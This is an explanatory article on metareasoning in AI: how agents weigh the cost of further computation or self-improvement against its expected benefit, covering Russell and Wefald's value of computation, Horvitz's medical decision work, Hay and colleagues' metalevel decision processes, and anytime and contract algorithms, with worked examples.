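# How artificial agents reason about the cost and value of improving their own procedures

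## What it means for an agent to reason about its own procedures

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Before choosing, most agents have to search through plans or simulate outcomes, which takes time and computing power. Metareasoning is reasoning about that work. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes it as working out how to solve problems with a limited amount of computation.

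For most of the field's history, researchers studied when an agent should stop thinking and act. Some AI agents can now rewrite their own code, so they also have to decide whether a better way of thinking would be worth the effort of building. AI safety researchers want to know where a long series of such changes might lead and whether it would be dangerous.

### Object level and metalevel

A delivery robot with twenty parcels to drop in a town could visit the addresses in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. That is too many to check, so its planner looks for a good order rather than the best one. If the robot has a 94-minute route after a second of search, it could search for another minute, which might shorten that route. Or it could keep the route and spend half an hour improving the planner itself, say by rewriting the code that estimates driving times, which might shorten every route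 from tomorrow on.

Planning and driving the round belong to the object level, which is the reasoning and acting that deals with the task itself. The metalevel is the reasoning that decides which object-level computations to run and when to stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) illustrate the distinction in *Selecting Computations* with a game-playing program. Its object-level problem is which move to make, and its metalevel problem is which future sequences of moves to explore before making it.

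Both of the robot's options require computation, which uses electricity and causes delay. The delay often matters more. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) built Protos, a program that weighed further calculation against immediate treatment in medical emergencies. In one of his models of a patient, the constant governing the loss from delay was ten times as large for left-ventricular failure (a failing heart) as for hypovolemia (low blood volume). The harm from another minute of calculation therefore depended on which condition the patient had, which the program was still trying to determine.

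The agent weighs the cost against the expected payoff, which is the average improvement across all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An extra minute of search may find nothing, in which case the robot keeps the round it had already planned. A rewritten planner, by contrast, affects every later round, so both its payoff and the damage from any unnoticed fault in the new code grow with the number of rounds still to drive.

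### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Allocating computation means dividing a limited amount of thinking among its possible uses. The robot does this when it spends its extra minute of planning on the crowded town centre rather than the suburban stops. This doesn't change its planner.

Learning changes what an agent knows or how well it performs, but the procedure it learns by stays the same. After a month the robot has better estimates of how long the high street takes at nine in the morning, but it still turns logged times into estimates using the rule its makers installed. Metalearning, or learning to learn, fits this definition less neatly, but it still fits. Griffiths describes an inner loop, in which a system learns particular tasks, and an outer loop, which tunes the system so that the inner loop works better. In the algorithm called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the outer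 loop adjusts the starting weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until a single training step on a new task leaves as little error as possible. The network comes to learn faster, but it does not rewrite either loop.

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own code, weights, tools or goals. The robot modifies itself when it rewrites its driving-time code. Self-modification can be hard to distinguish from learning, because ordinary training also changes a network's weights. The useful test is whether a fixed algorithm applies the change or the agent itself proposes it. Changes that an agent proposes must pass an acceptance gate before they take effect. This gate may be a mathematical proof, a set of tests or a human reviewer.

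Self-improvement is recursive when each improvement also makes the agent better at improving itself further. The new driving-time code does not meet this condition, because better traffic estimates don't make the robot better at programming. The robot would meet it by improving its code-writing tool and then using the improved tool to write a better one. Evidence that an agent can modify itself therefore does not show that it can improve recursively. The mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which recursive improvement takes an agent far beyond human ability.

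### Expected utility and the Markov decision process

Decision theory represents preferences by a number, the utility $u(x)$ of each outcome $x$. If $p(x \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ after action $a$, the expected utility of the action is

$$EU(a) = \sum_x p(x \mid a)\,u(x),$$

and a rational agent, on the classical view, picks the action for which this sum is largest.

Suppose the robot can drive the last leg of its round by the main road, which takes 20 minutes, or over a swing bridge, which takes 14 minutes if the bridge is open to traffic and 40 if it is not. The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the bridge being open. If utility is minus the travel time in minutes, the main road has an expected utility of −20 and the bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−14) + 0.3 × (−40) = −21.8, so the robot should take the main road.

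The formula covers the choice of road and leaves out the thinking that led to it. Griffiths sets beside it the quantity that a metareasoning agent maximises, over computations $c$ instead of actions:

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x \mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c).$$

$E$ is the expected value, and $p_c$ is the agent's probabilities after running computation $c$. Suppose the robot has the harbour's tide tables and ship bookings in memory, and can calculate from them in one minute whether the bridge will be open. There is a 0.7 probability that it will then take the bridge, a 14-minute drive. Otherwise it will take the main road, which takes 20 minutes. The expected drive is 15.8 minutes, so the expected total with the calculation is 16.8 minutes, 3.2 minutes less than if the robot set off at once.

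The 0.7 is odd because the robot already holds every fact it needs, and an ideal reasoner would have drawn the conclusion as soon as it had them. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, points out that the ideal theory assumes a degree of this "logical omniscience", which real decision makers lack. Metareasoning does not make this assumption and treats the result of an unfinished calculation as an uncertain event.

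An agent usually makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and its value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows the policy. For the robot on the road, a state might include its position, its battery charge and the parcels it still carries.

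Hay and colleagues use the same model for thinking. In their metalevel decision process a state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far, which determines its beliefs. The agent can run another computation, at a cost $c$, or stop and act. If it stops in state $s$ it receives $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, where $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of object-level action $i$ in the light of those results. The value of a policy then comes to

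$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right],$$

with $N$ the number of computations before the agent stops and $S_N$ the state in which it stops. At the bridge, stopping at once is worth −20 and calculating first is worth −15.8 − 1 = −16.8.

Hay and colleagues acknowledge that a constant $c$ is a simplification, and it can leave out a lot, as in the case of Horvitz's patients. The model also assumes a fixed set of computations. A robot that rewrites its planner changes that set and the resources each computation uses, so a process defined for the old planner does not cover the rewrite. One can add the rewrite as another action, but that requires probabilities for how the new planner will perform, which are hard to get before anyone has built it.

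### Where the ideas came from

The economist Herbert Simon began the argument by attacking the model of the perfectly rational chooser, who has complete information and can solve any optimisation problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon called in 1955 for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have, and the term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957. He proposed satisficing, which means setting a threshold and accepting an option that meets it. A satisficing robot might take the first round it finds under 100 minutes.

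Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to illustrate how limited computation affects a solution. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. These methods are much worse by move count but better for a brain that has to store and run them.

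Satisficing does not specify where the threshold should lie. For this reason, Horvitz argued, systems built in Simon's tradition may fall far short of the utility they could have reached, with the largest losses in high-stakes work such as medicine. His alternative drew on decision analysis, a field that Ronald Howard, his dissertation adviser at Stanford, had helped to found.

Howard's 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), calculates what information is worth to a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknowns. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected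 profit by only 1/96, while knowing the rival's bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company could then decide whether to win. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. No real investigation can do better than the clairvoyant, so these figures are upper limits on what investigating the same unknowns is worth.

Two years later, Matheson (1968) applied the method to calculation itself in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*. Matheson kept the bidding problem, restated it in millions of dollars, and compared several ways to study the company's cost before bidding. Building a prototype would reveal the cost exactly. A complete analysis would show which of two probability distributions the cost follows, and a Monte Carlo analysis would draw a few random samples from that distribution.

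| Before bidding, the company… | Expected profit | Price of the analysis | Expected profit after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing further | $281,250 | $0 | $281,250 |
| builds a prototype | $291,667 | $20,000 | $271,667 |
| makes a complete analysis | $284,722 | $3,000 | $281,722 |
| draws one sample | $282,400 | $750 | $281,650 |
| draws three samples | $283,520 | $1,450 | $282,070 |
| draws four samples | $283,830 | $1,800 | $282,030 |

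Taking three samples is the best option, but it gains only $820 over bidding at once. The prototype clearly fails Howard's test, since perfect knowledge of the cost is worth $10,417 and the prototype costs nearly twice that. Matheson doesn't include the cost of comparing the options, which could easily cancel the $820 gain.

Good reached a similar idea independently. In 1968 he proposed choosing lines of search in chess by their expected benefit to the decision. He later called the general principle Type II rationality, in contrast to Type I rationality, the ordinary ideal of maximising expected utility. Doyle summarises Type II rationality as making ideal decisions while taking the cost of deliberation into account. This standard is still demanding, because finding the ideal amount of deliberation may itself take a lot of deliberation.

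### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem holds whenever its assumptions do. The formula for $V^{\pi}$ above, for example, is exact for an agent that has a probability model of its computations and incurs the same penalty for each. Finding out whether a given robot resembles that agent requires measurement. Theorems are strongest when they rule things out, because a single counterexample disproves a general claim.

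Experiments can show cause and effect, because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Hay and colleagues tested their rules for choosing simulations against UCB1, a standard rule for dividing trials among options, and their rules did better on a range of selection problems and in Go. They showed this only for the problems and computing budgets they tested. In experiments on language models, a finding about one model with one set of tools also may not hold for the model's successor.

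AI companies can observe things that outside researchers cannot, such as how much of their code AI systems write and what goes wrong when agents run for days on real work. Their records can establish that an event took place, but they are much weaker evidence of its effects. The company chooses what to count and publish, and its staff, computing power and models all change at once, so there is rarely a comparison group to show how fast the research would have gone without AI.

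Growth models are sets of equations that link the speed of research to the results of earlier research. Economists can use them to work out how much easier each improvement must make the next one for progress to run away, and what would make it level off. The equations can't show how much easier each improvement actually makes the next. Where there are no data, researchers ask experts, whose answers show what informed people believe and how widely they disagree. Weather forecasters earn trust because thousands of their forecasts can be checked against the weather, but there is no past case of runaway self-improvement against which to check experts' forecasts.

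## The value of one more computation

The robot's calculation at the swing bridge was worth a minute's delay because it could change which road the robot took. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, at the University of California, Berkeley, generalized this idea. Thinking affects the outside world only by taking up time, so they defined the value of a computation by its effect on the action that follows.

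### Russell and Wefald's definition

At any moment an agent has a default action, $\alpha$, which is the one that looks best so far. It can take $\alpha$ at once, or it can run a computation $S$ and then take whichever action looks best by that time, $\alpha_S$. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the derivation from Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. The value of $S$ is the difference between the two outcomes:

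$$V(S) = U([\alpha_S,[S]]) - U([\alpha]).$$

Here $[S]$ is the state of the world when the computation ends, including the time that has passed, and $[\alpha_S,[S]]$ is the result of taking $\alpha_S$ in that state.

Russell and Wefald then separated the cost of time from everything else. They assumed that an action has an intrinsic utility $U_I$, and that delay takes away an amount $TC(|S|)$ that depends only on how long the computation lasts. This gives

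$$V(S) = \big[U_I(\alpha_S) - U_I(\alpha)\big] - TC(|S|).$$

The term in square brackets is the benefit of the computation. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) calls its expected value the intrinsic value of information. Separating this benefit from the cost of time suits the delivery robot, which loses a minute whichever road it then takes. It suits a doctor less well, because delay may harm a patient who needs treatment and make no difference to one who doesn't.

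The agent can't know $V(S)$ before running $S$, so it has to work with an expectation. If $\hat U_i$ is the estimate of action $i$'s intrinsic utility after the computation, then

$$E[V(S)] = E\big[\max_i \hat U_i\big] - E\big[\hat U_\alpha\big] - TC(|S|).$$

At the bridge, the one-minute calculation raised the expected utility of the drive from −20 to −15.8, a benefit of 4.2 minutes. Subtracting the minute spent calculating leaves a value of 3.2. The benefit can never be negative, because the highest of the agent's new estimates is at least as high as its new estimate for $\alpha$. As long as those estimates are trustworthy, more thinking has no expected downside apart from the time and other resources it uses.

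An ideal agent would keep running the computation with the highest expected value until none had a positive value, and would then act. But a computation's value often depends on the computations that follow it. For example, searching one move deeper in chess may show only that a still deeper search is needed. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from running it and continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Calculating this value exactly requires planning all the agent's future computations, which may take more work than solving the original problem.

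Russell and Wefald made two simplifying assumptions: the agent compares single computations instead of sequences of them ("meta-greedy"), and it acts as soon as the chosen computation ends ("single-step"). Together these give the myopic rule, under which the agent chooses as if it could run at most one more computation. Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, while expanding far fewer of them.

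### Computations that cannot change the decision

Much of the saving came from skipping work that could not affect the choice of move. Suppose a computation will revise the estimate for one action other than the default. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives its expected benefit as

$$E[\Delta] = \int_{u_\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x - u_\alpha)\,dx,$$

where $u_\alpha$ is the expected utility of the default action and $p(x)$ is the probability density of the revised estimate. The integral starts at $u_\alpha$ because a revised estimate below that level leaves the agent doing what it would have done anyway.

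Suppose a robot plans to take the main road, which takes 20 minutes, and expects the coast road to take 22. A one-minute traffic calculation will revise the coast-road estimate to 14, 22 or 30 minutes, with equal probability. Only an estimate of 14 would change the robot's route, and it would save 6 minutes. The expected benefit is therefore 6/3 = 2 minutes, or 1 minute after subtracting the time spent calculating. If the calculation could only revise the estimate to 21, 22 or 23, it would still make the estimate more accurate, but the robot would waste a minute because it would take the main road whatever the result.

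A calculation about the main road is useful only if it might make the main road look worse than the best alternative. Whether a calculation concerns the main road or an alternative, the useful ones tend to be about closely matched options and very uncertain estimates, and the agent can leave a clearly inferior option poorly understood.

In a game, a new estimate deep in the search can affect the move at the top only through several choices in between. The program assumes that it will pick its own best continuation and that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. If one reply already refutes a move, examining the other replies more closely won't change that. For each position, Russell calculates the value it must reach to have any effect at the top, and the highest value that any rise in it could give the top-level move. When that highest value is below $u_\alpha$,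 the program can ignore the position and everything beneath it.

Alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time, skips positions that provably cannot affect the choice of move. Russell's program also skipped positions that were merely unlikely to affect it. Against alpha-beta looking two moves ahead, it won eight games and lost eight, and examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, it won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger. The position counts also leave out the work of evaluating the formulas, which took so much computation that Russell relied on approximations and tables prepared in advance.

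### Horvitz's expected value of computation

At Stanford, Eric Horvitz was developing a similar measure for medical decisions. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation (EVC) as the net change in utility that an agent expects from spending more resources on a problem:

$$EVC(r') = \sum_{v'} u_c(v', r')\,p(v' \mid r') - u_c(v, r).$$

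In this formula, $v$ describes the present result and $r$ the resources already spent, while $v'$ and $r'$ describe the same things after more computation. The "comprehensive" utility $u_c$ covers both the quality of the result and the cost of reaching it. When $u_c$ is the sum of these two parts, the EVC is the gain in quality minus the extra cost, as in Russell and Wefald's formula.

The two approaches differ mainly in what they evaluate. Russell and Wefald estimated the value of individual computational steps, which helps a program choose where in a tree to search. Horvitz and his colleagues estimated the value of giving more time to an algorithm that gradually refines an answer, which helps a program decide when to interrupt it. Horvitz's group also let the cost of delay depend on the patient's condition and the treatment.

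Their main example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and isn't treated immediately, she has a high risk of cardiac arrest. If her distress is only mild, putting her on a ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The right decision depends on whether the probability of respiratory failure exceeds a threshold $p^*$, at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. This threshold changes with each minute because later treatment helps less.

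The program already has the evidence about her symptoms. What it lacks is the probability that this evidence implies, which it has to calculate from a belief network, a graph of medical propositions and the probabilistic links between them. Horvitz and colleagues write $\phi$ for the probability that the program would report if it could finish. Until then it has only a distribution $p(\phi)$ over possible answers, and if it must act now it should act on the mean, $\langle\phi\rangle$. The value of finishing instantly is

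$$EVPC = \int p(\phi)\,\max_D u(D,\phi)\,d\phi - \max_D u(D,\langle\phi\rangle),$$

where $D$ is the decision to treat or not to treat. They call this the expected value of perfect computation. Like the price of Howard's clairvoyant, it is an upper limit, since no real calculation is instantaneous. For a real one, the program replaces the final answer with the range of beliefs it might hold after $t$ more seconds, and counts the harm done by waiting that long.

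Protos alternated between computing and checking whether the expected value of computation (EVC) was still positive. Horvitz and colleagues tested the approach on a 37-node intensive-care network, using a method that splits the calculation into smaller problems and keeps upper and lower bounds on the answer. One way of splitting the network produced 144 problems. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved every 36 seconds on the computers of the day and was about 0.25 after 72 seconds.

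If the bounds on the probability are 0.55 and 0.80 and the threshold is 0.4, every possible final answer favours the ventilator, so further calculation has no value and the delay could harm the patient. In results they describe as preliminary, Horvitz and colleagues found cases in which the program could settle the decision well before it had the exact probability. The cases combined sample updates of a network with estimated utilities, so they show that the arithmetic can work in a realistic medical model, but they are not evidence about patient outcomes.

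### Thinking as a series of decisions

Hay and colleagues value a whole sequence of computations using their metalevel decision process, in which a state $s$ is the list of results so far. Running a computation $E$ adds its result to the list and gives a reward of $-c$, while stopping gives a reward of $\max_i \mu_i(s)$.

The full value of a computation then has a compact form. Let $Q^*(s,E)$ be the expected total reward if the agent runs $E$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally from then on. The value of the computation is $Q^*(s,E) - \max_i \mu_i(s)$, and the agent should continue whenever this is positive for some $E$. The myopic rule replaces $Q^*$ with

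$$Q^m(s,E) = -c + E\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_1)\big],$$

where $S_1$ is the state after one computation.

Hay and colleagues proved a limit on how much an optimal agent computes on average. If $N$ is the number of computations and $U_i$ the true utility of action $i$, then

$$E[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big(E\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the value of perfect information. No set of computations can improve the decision by more than perfect information would. An optimal agent does at least as well as one that stops at once, so its expected spending on computation, $cE[N]$, cannot exceed the improvement in its decision. If perfect information is worth 10 minutes to the robot and each computation takes half a minute, the optimal policy runs at most 20 computations on average.

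They also proved that the myopic rule never computes in a state where the optimal policy would stop. If computing once and then stopping is better than stopping now, then stopping now can't be optimal. But the myopic rule may stop when the optimal policy would continue. It often takes several results to change which action an agent prefers, and the myopic rule assigns no value to a result that is useful only in combination with later ones.

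### A known option against an unknown one

Suppose an agent must choose between an option known to be worth 1/2 and one that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can simulate the second option at a cost of $c$ per run. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations, its estimate of the success rate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

The unknown option also has an estimated value of 1/2 initially. A successful simulation would raise the estimate to 2/3. A failure would lower it to 1/3, and the agent would take the known option, which is worth 1/2. The expected utility after one simulation is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12. This is 1/12 more than the agent would expect from stopping, so it should run the simulation if the cost is less than 1/12.

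If the simulation succeeds, the agent's estimate is 2/3. Another success would raise it to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, equal to the value of the known option. Neither result would give the agent a reason to switch, so another simulation is worth exactly 0, and the myopic rule stops here however little computation it would take.

Two failures in a row, however, would change the decision. The agent can plan to simulate once more and, if that run fails, simulate again. The first of these runs fails with probability 1/3, which brings the estimate back to 1/2. The second would then move it to 3/5 or 2/5 with equal probability, a gain of 1/2 × (3/5 − 1/2) = 1/20. The plan's expected gain is therefore 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/60. It always uses one simulation and uses another a third of the time, so its expected cost is $4c/3$. At $c = 0.01$ the expected cost is 0.0133 and the expected gain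 is 0.0167, so the optimal policy is to continue. The same calculation applies if the first simulation fails, with the two options swapped.

Working backwards through the possible states gives the complete comparison for $c = 0.01$.

| Policy | Average number of simulations | Expected utility before costs | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Myopic rule | 1 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
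| Optimal policy | 2.8 | 0.605 | 0.577 |
| Learn the exact success rate for free | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The myopic rule achieves most of the available gain here, but it can miss much more of that gain when there are many options, as in the experiments below.

Hay and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many simulations the optimal policy runs in problems of this form. If the known option is worth $\lambda$, one more simulation after the first $n$ can gain at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Once this bound is no greater than $c$, the myopic rule stops in the present state and in every state that could follow, and they showed that the optimal policy then stops too. The optimal policy therefore runs at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations, or 22 for $\lambda = 1/2$ and $c = 0.01$. This limit is loose, since the optimal policy in the table never runs more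 than five. But it leaves a finite number of states to check, so a computer can find the optimal policy exactly.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the agent knows that the uncertain option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Its beliefs then depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. At a cost of 0.005 per simulation, the optimal policy continues while this difference is −1, 0 or 1 and stops when it reaches −2 or 2. A success and a failure cancel out, returning the agent to its earlier beliefs, so it continues again. From a difference of 0, this happens in the next two simulations with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, apparently by mistake).

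The optimal policy uses 3.6 simulations on average in this example, but about 3 runs in 10,000 are still going after 20 simulations. By then the agent has spent 0.1, more than the 1/12 that perfect information was worth at the start. A rational agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, because it can't recover what it has already spent and the next simulation is worth as much as the first was. The probability of continuing forever is zero, although no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough.

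### Why bandit rules solve a different problem

When Hay and colleagues wrote, game programs commonly chose which simulations to run using rules borrowed from bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over a long series of pulls. One such rule, UCB1, adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, larger for machines the gambler has tried less often, and picks the machine with the highest total. UCT, the method at the core of the successful Go program MoGo, applies UCB1 at every level of a game tree.

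A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but a program that simulates a bad move loses only a little computing time, usually the same amount as for a good move. UCB1 was designed for the gambler's problem, so it simulates moves with low estimates too rarely, even when a few simulations might show that one of them is the best. It also has no rule for stopping, because the gambler's series of pulls has no natural end, whereas a game program eventually has to move.

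Bandit theory also has a famous shortcut that fails for metareasoning. In bandit problems with independent machines and a constant discount on future winnings, the gambler can calculate a number, called an index, for each machine from that machine's history alone. Always choosing the machine with the highest index is optimal. Hay and colleagues give a counterexample for computations. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent can find out the true value of either, which reduces its payoff by 0.2 each time. It also has a third option whose value it already knows.

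If the third option is worth 0, the agent should look at A first, because doing so has an expected utility of 1.05, against 1.0125 for looking at B first and 1 for stopping. If the third option is worth 1, looking at B first is better, with an expected utility of 1.20 against 1.1375 for looking at A first. A and B are the same in both cases, so any index calculated from each option separately would rank them in the same order both times. The third option matters because the agent falls back on it if B turns out badly. When the fallback is worth 0, the agent would still take B at 0.25, so learning that B is bad would change its choice only if A looked better. When the fallback is worth 1, the agent would do better to take it than to take B at 0.25.

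### Tests in selection problems and games

Because the myopic rule stops too early and the optimal policy takes a lot of computation to find, Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the "blinkered" policy. It considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. In the known-versus-unknown example, the blinkered policy is optimal because only one option is uncertain. With several uncertain options it may not be optimal, but it is never worse than the myopic rule.

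They compared these policies on simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, over a wide range of computing costs and 1,000 trials. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best option plus the cost of the simulations. The blinkered policy did significantly better than every other policy tested. The myopic rule soon stopped improving as the cost of computation fell, because it quickly reached states where no single simulation could change the choice. UCB1 did worse even with a good stopping rule, so the way it chose what to simulate also hurt its results.

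The blinkered policy needs prior probabilities for the success rates, which a Go program doesn't have. For such cases, Hay and colleagues derived upper limits, valid for any prior probabilities, on the value of further simulations. With fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations, rules based on these limits again beat UCB1 by a considerable margin.

For Go, they modified Pachi, a strong program at the time, to use their rule to choose which of its immediate moves to simulate. It kept UCT deeper in the tree. The new version stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a set threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets. Stopping early led to bad moves when the budget was small, and the saved simulations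 added little when it was large. The 64% reflects both the different choice of simulations and the saving of some for later, so it does not show how much the choice alone contributed.

The theory does not fully match the game, either. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) objects that Hay and colleagues treat each immediate move as if it had a fixed expected reward, when the reward depends on how the program will play afterwards. Hay and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the results for each immediate move drift as UCT learns and changes its behaviour deeper in the tree. They argue that the method works well in practice, and the Go results support this for that program and board size.

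Researchers later tried learning the metalevel policy instead of deriving it. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* describes a family of policies that includes UCT and AlphaGo, the Go program guided by neural networks. Starting from UCT, Hay used reinforcement learning to find policies that played the board game Hex better than UCT with a small number of computations. Others have trained language models with rewards based on the value of computation.

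The one-step rule is still in use. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies it to a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. A planner proposes many candidate sequences of actions, and the network can refine its prediction for each step of each candidate up to four times. In principle, it should keep refining while the expected gain in the planner's final result outweighs the extra computation. The system cannot observe that gain without knowing how the task would have gone otherwise. Instead, it learns during training to predict how much each refinement will reduce the error in the predicted state, and it keeps refining while the predicted reduction is above a threshold. This error is much easier to measure, but a refinement can reduce it without changing which action the planner chooses.

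## Algorithms that can be stopped at any time

Stopping a calculation early only helps if the program already has an answer to act on. Suppose the delivery robot's planner checks possible orders for the twenty stops one by one and reports a route only when it has finished. If the robot interrupts this planner after a minute, the robot has no route. Another planner might start with any route and swap stops wherever a swap makes the route shorter. The robot can interrupt this second planner after a second or an hour and still have a complete route, though the route will usually be shorter after an hour.

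The second planner is an anytime algorithm, which returns an answer whenever the agent interrupts it and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the idea in 1988 in work on planning under time pressure. Horvitz was developing what he called flexible computation in the same years, and Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) describe the two models as essentially identical in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*. Research on how long language models should think also draws on this work, as *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) recounts.

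### Performance profiles

To decide how long to run an anytime algorithm, an agent needs to know how quickly the answers improve. That requires a measure of quality, and *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes three. Certainty is the probability that the answer is correct, accuracy is how close it is to the exact answer, and specificity is how much detail it contains. A planner that first chooses districts and then streets improves in specificity, because its early plans are correct but vague.

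A performance profile gives the quality of an algorithm's answer after a given running time. The simplest kind is deterministic, a function $Q(t)$ that gives one quality for each time $t$. It suits an algorithm that performs about the same on every problem. A probabilistic profile gives the chance $\Pr(q \mid t)$ of reaching quality $q$ after time $t$. For example, the robot's planner might have a 30% chance of finding a route at most 5% longer than the shortest one after ten seconds. A conditional profile also depends on the quality of the algorithm's input, since ten seconds of planning may produce a worse route with a poor map than with a good one.

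Researchers build a profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality of its answer at fixed intervals. Most profiles rise steeply and then flatten, because the easy improvements come first. These diminishing returns make it much easier to decide when to stop.

### When to stop

Suppose an answer is worth its quality $Q(t)$, and running the algorithm for time $t$ costs $C(t)$. The agent wants to maximise $Q(t) - C(t)$, so it should continue while the next moment adds more quality than cost, and stop when the two are equal:

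$$Q'(t) = C'(t).$$

Suppose an algorithm's result has quality $1 - e^{-t}$ after $t$ seconds, and each second subtracts 0.1 from its net value. Quality rises at a rate of $e^{-t}$, which falls to 0.1 at $t = \ln 10$, or about 2.3 seconds, so the agent should stop then. The quality is 0.9 and the time penalty is 0.23, for a net value of 0.67. Stopping at 1.6 or 3 seconds would still yield 0.64 or 0.65, so the agent loses little by missing the exact moment. If each second subtracted 0.2, the best stopping time would be $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 seconds. If each second subtracted 1 or more, the agent should not run the algorithm at all.

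Zilberstein proved that this rule is optimal, for small enough time steps, if each further moment improves the result less and costs more than the one before. Under these conditions, once the gain from continuing falls below the cost, it stays below. If the agent can also predict quality and cost exactly, it can set the stopping time in advance and need not monitor the algorithm.

The rule can stop too soon when returns don't diminish. For example, a planner's output might stay at quality 0.3 for two seconds while it processes a map, then jump to 0.9 in the third, and each second of delay might subtract 0.1 from its value. The first second adds nothing, so an agent that looks one second ahead stops immediately with 0.3, although waiting three seconds would have given it 0.6. Hansen and Zilberstein mention a real method for calculating probabilities in belief networks whose results are expected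 to improve little at first and substantially later. Horvitz suggested looking several steps ahead when estimating the value of continuing.

### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

Some algorithms also give better results with more time, but their running time must be set in advance. In 1991 Russell and Zilberstein named these contract algorithms, to distinguish them from interruptible ones. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of approximation by dynamic programming, which fills in a table of partial results. More time allows a better approximation, but the program may have no useful answer until it has filled in the important entries. Contract algorithms are often easier to write and maintain, but a robot that may have to move at any moment can't rely on one.

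Russell and Zilberstein found a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs it with a contract of one second, then restarts it with contracts of two, four, eight seconds and so on, keeping the answer from the longest completed contract. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends, because the agent has spent nearly all of that contract's time but has no answer from it yet.

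| Contract in progress | Ends at | Longest completed contract | Elapsed time ÷ longest completed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2 s | 3.5 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 16 s | 31 s | 8 s | 3.875 |

If the longest completed contract lasted $L$ seconds, the shorter ones before it took $L - 1$ seconds in total, and the unfinished one would take $2L$ to finish. The elapsed time is therefore at most $4L - 1$ seconds. The interruptible version would always do at least as well on a machine four times as fast as a contract algorithm that knew the deadline from the start would do on the original machine. Researchers call this factor the acceleration ratio.

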